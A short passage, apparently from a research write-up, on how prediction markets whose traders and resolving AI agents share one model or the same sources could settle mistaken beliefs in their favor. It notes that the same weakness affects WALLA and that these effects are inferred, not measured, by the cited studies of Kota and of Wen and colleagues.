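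The risk is greater if the traders and the resolving agents are copies of one model or read the same sources. Both could then hold the same mistaken belief, and the resolving agents would settle the market in its favor, so overconfident traders would not take the losses that should reduce their weight. WALLA has the same weakness, since agents that were right would learn to stake less if the recorded outcome were wrong.

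These effects on later weights are inferences from the payment rules, not measurements. Kota compared the models' answers with Kalshi's official outcomes but did not simulate traders, payouts or later questions. Wen and colleagues measured agreement with past resolutions but did not track the traders' money.
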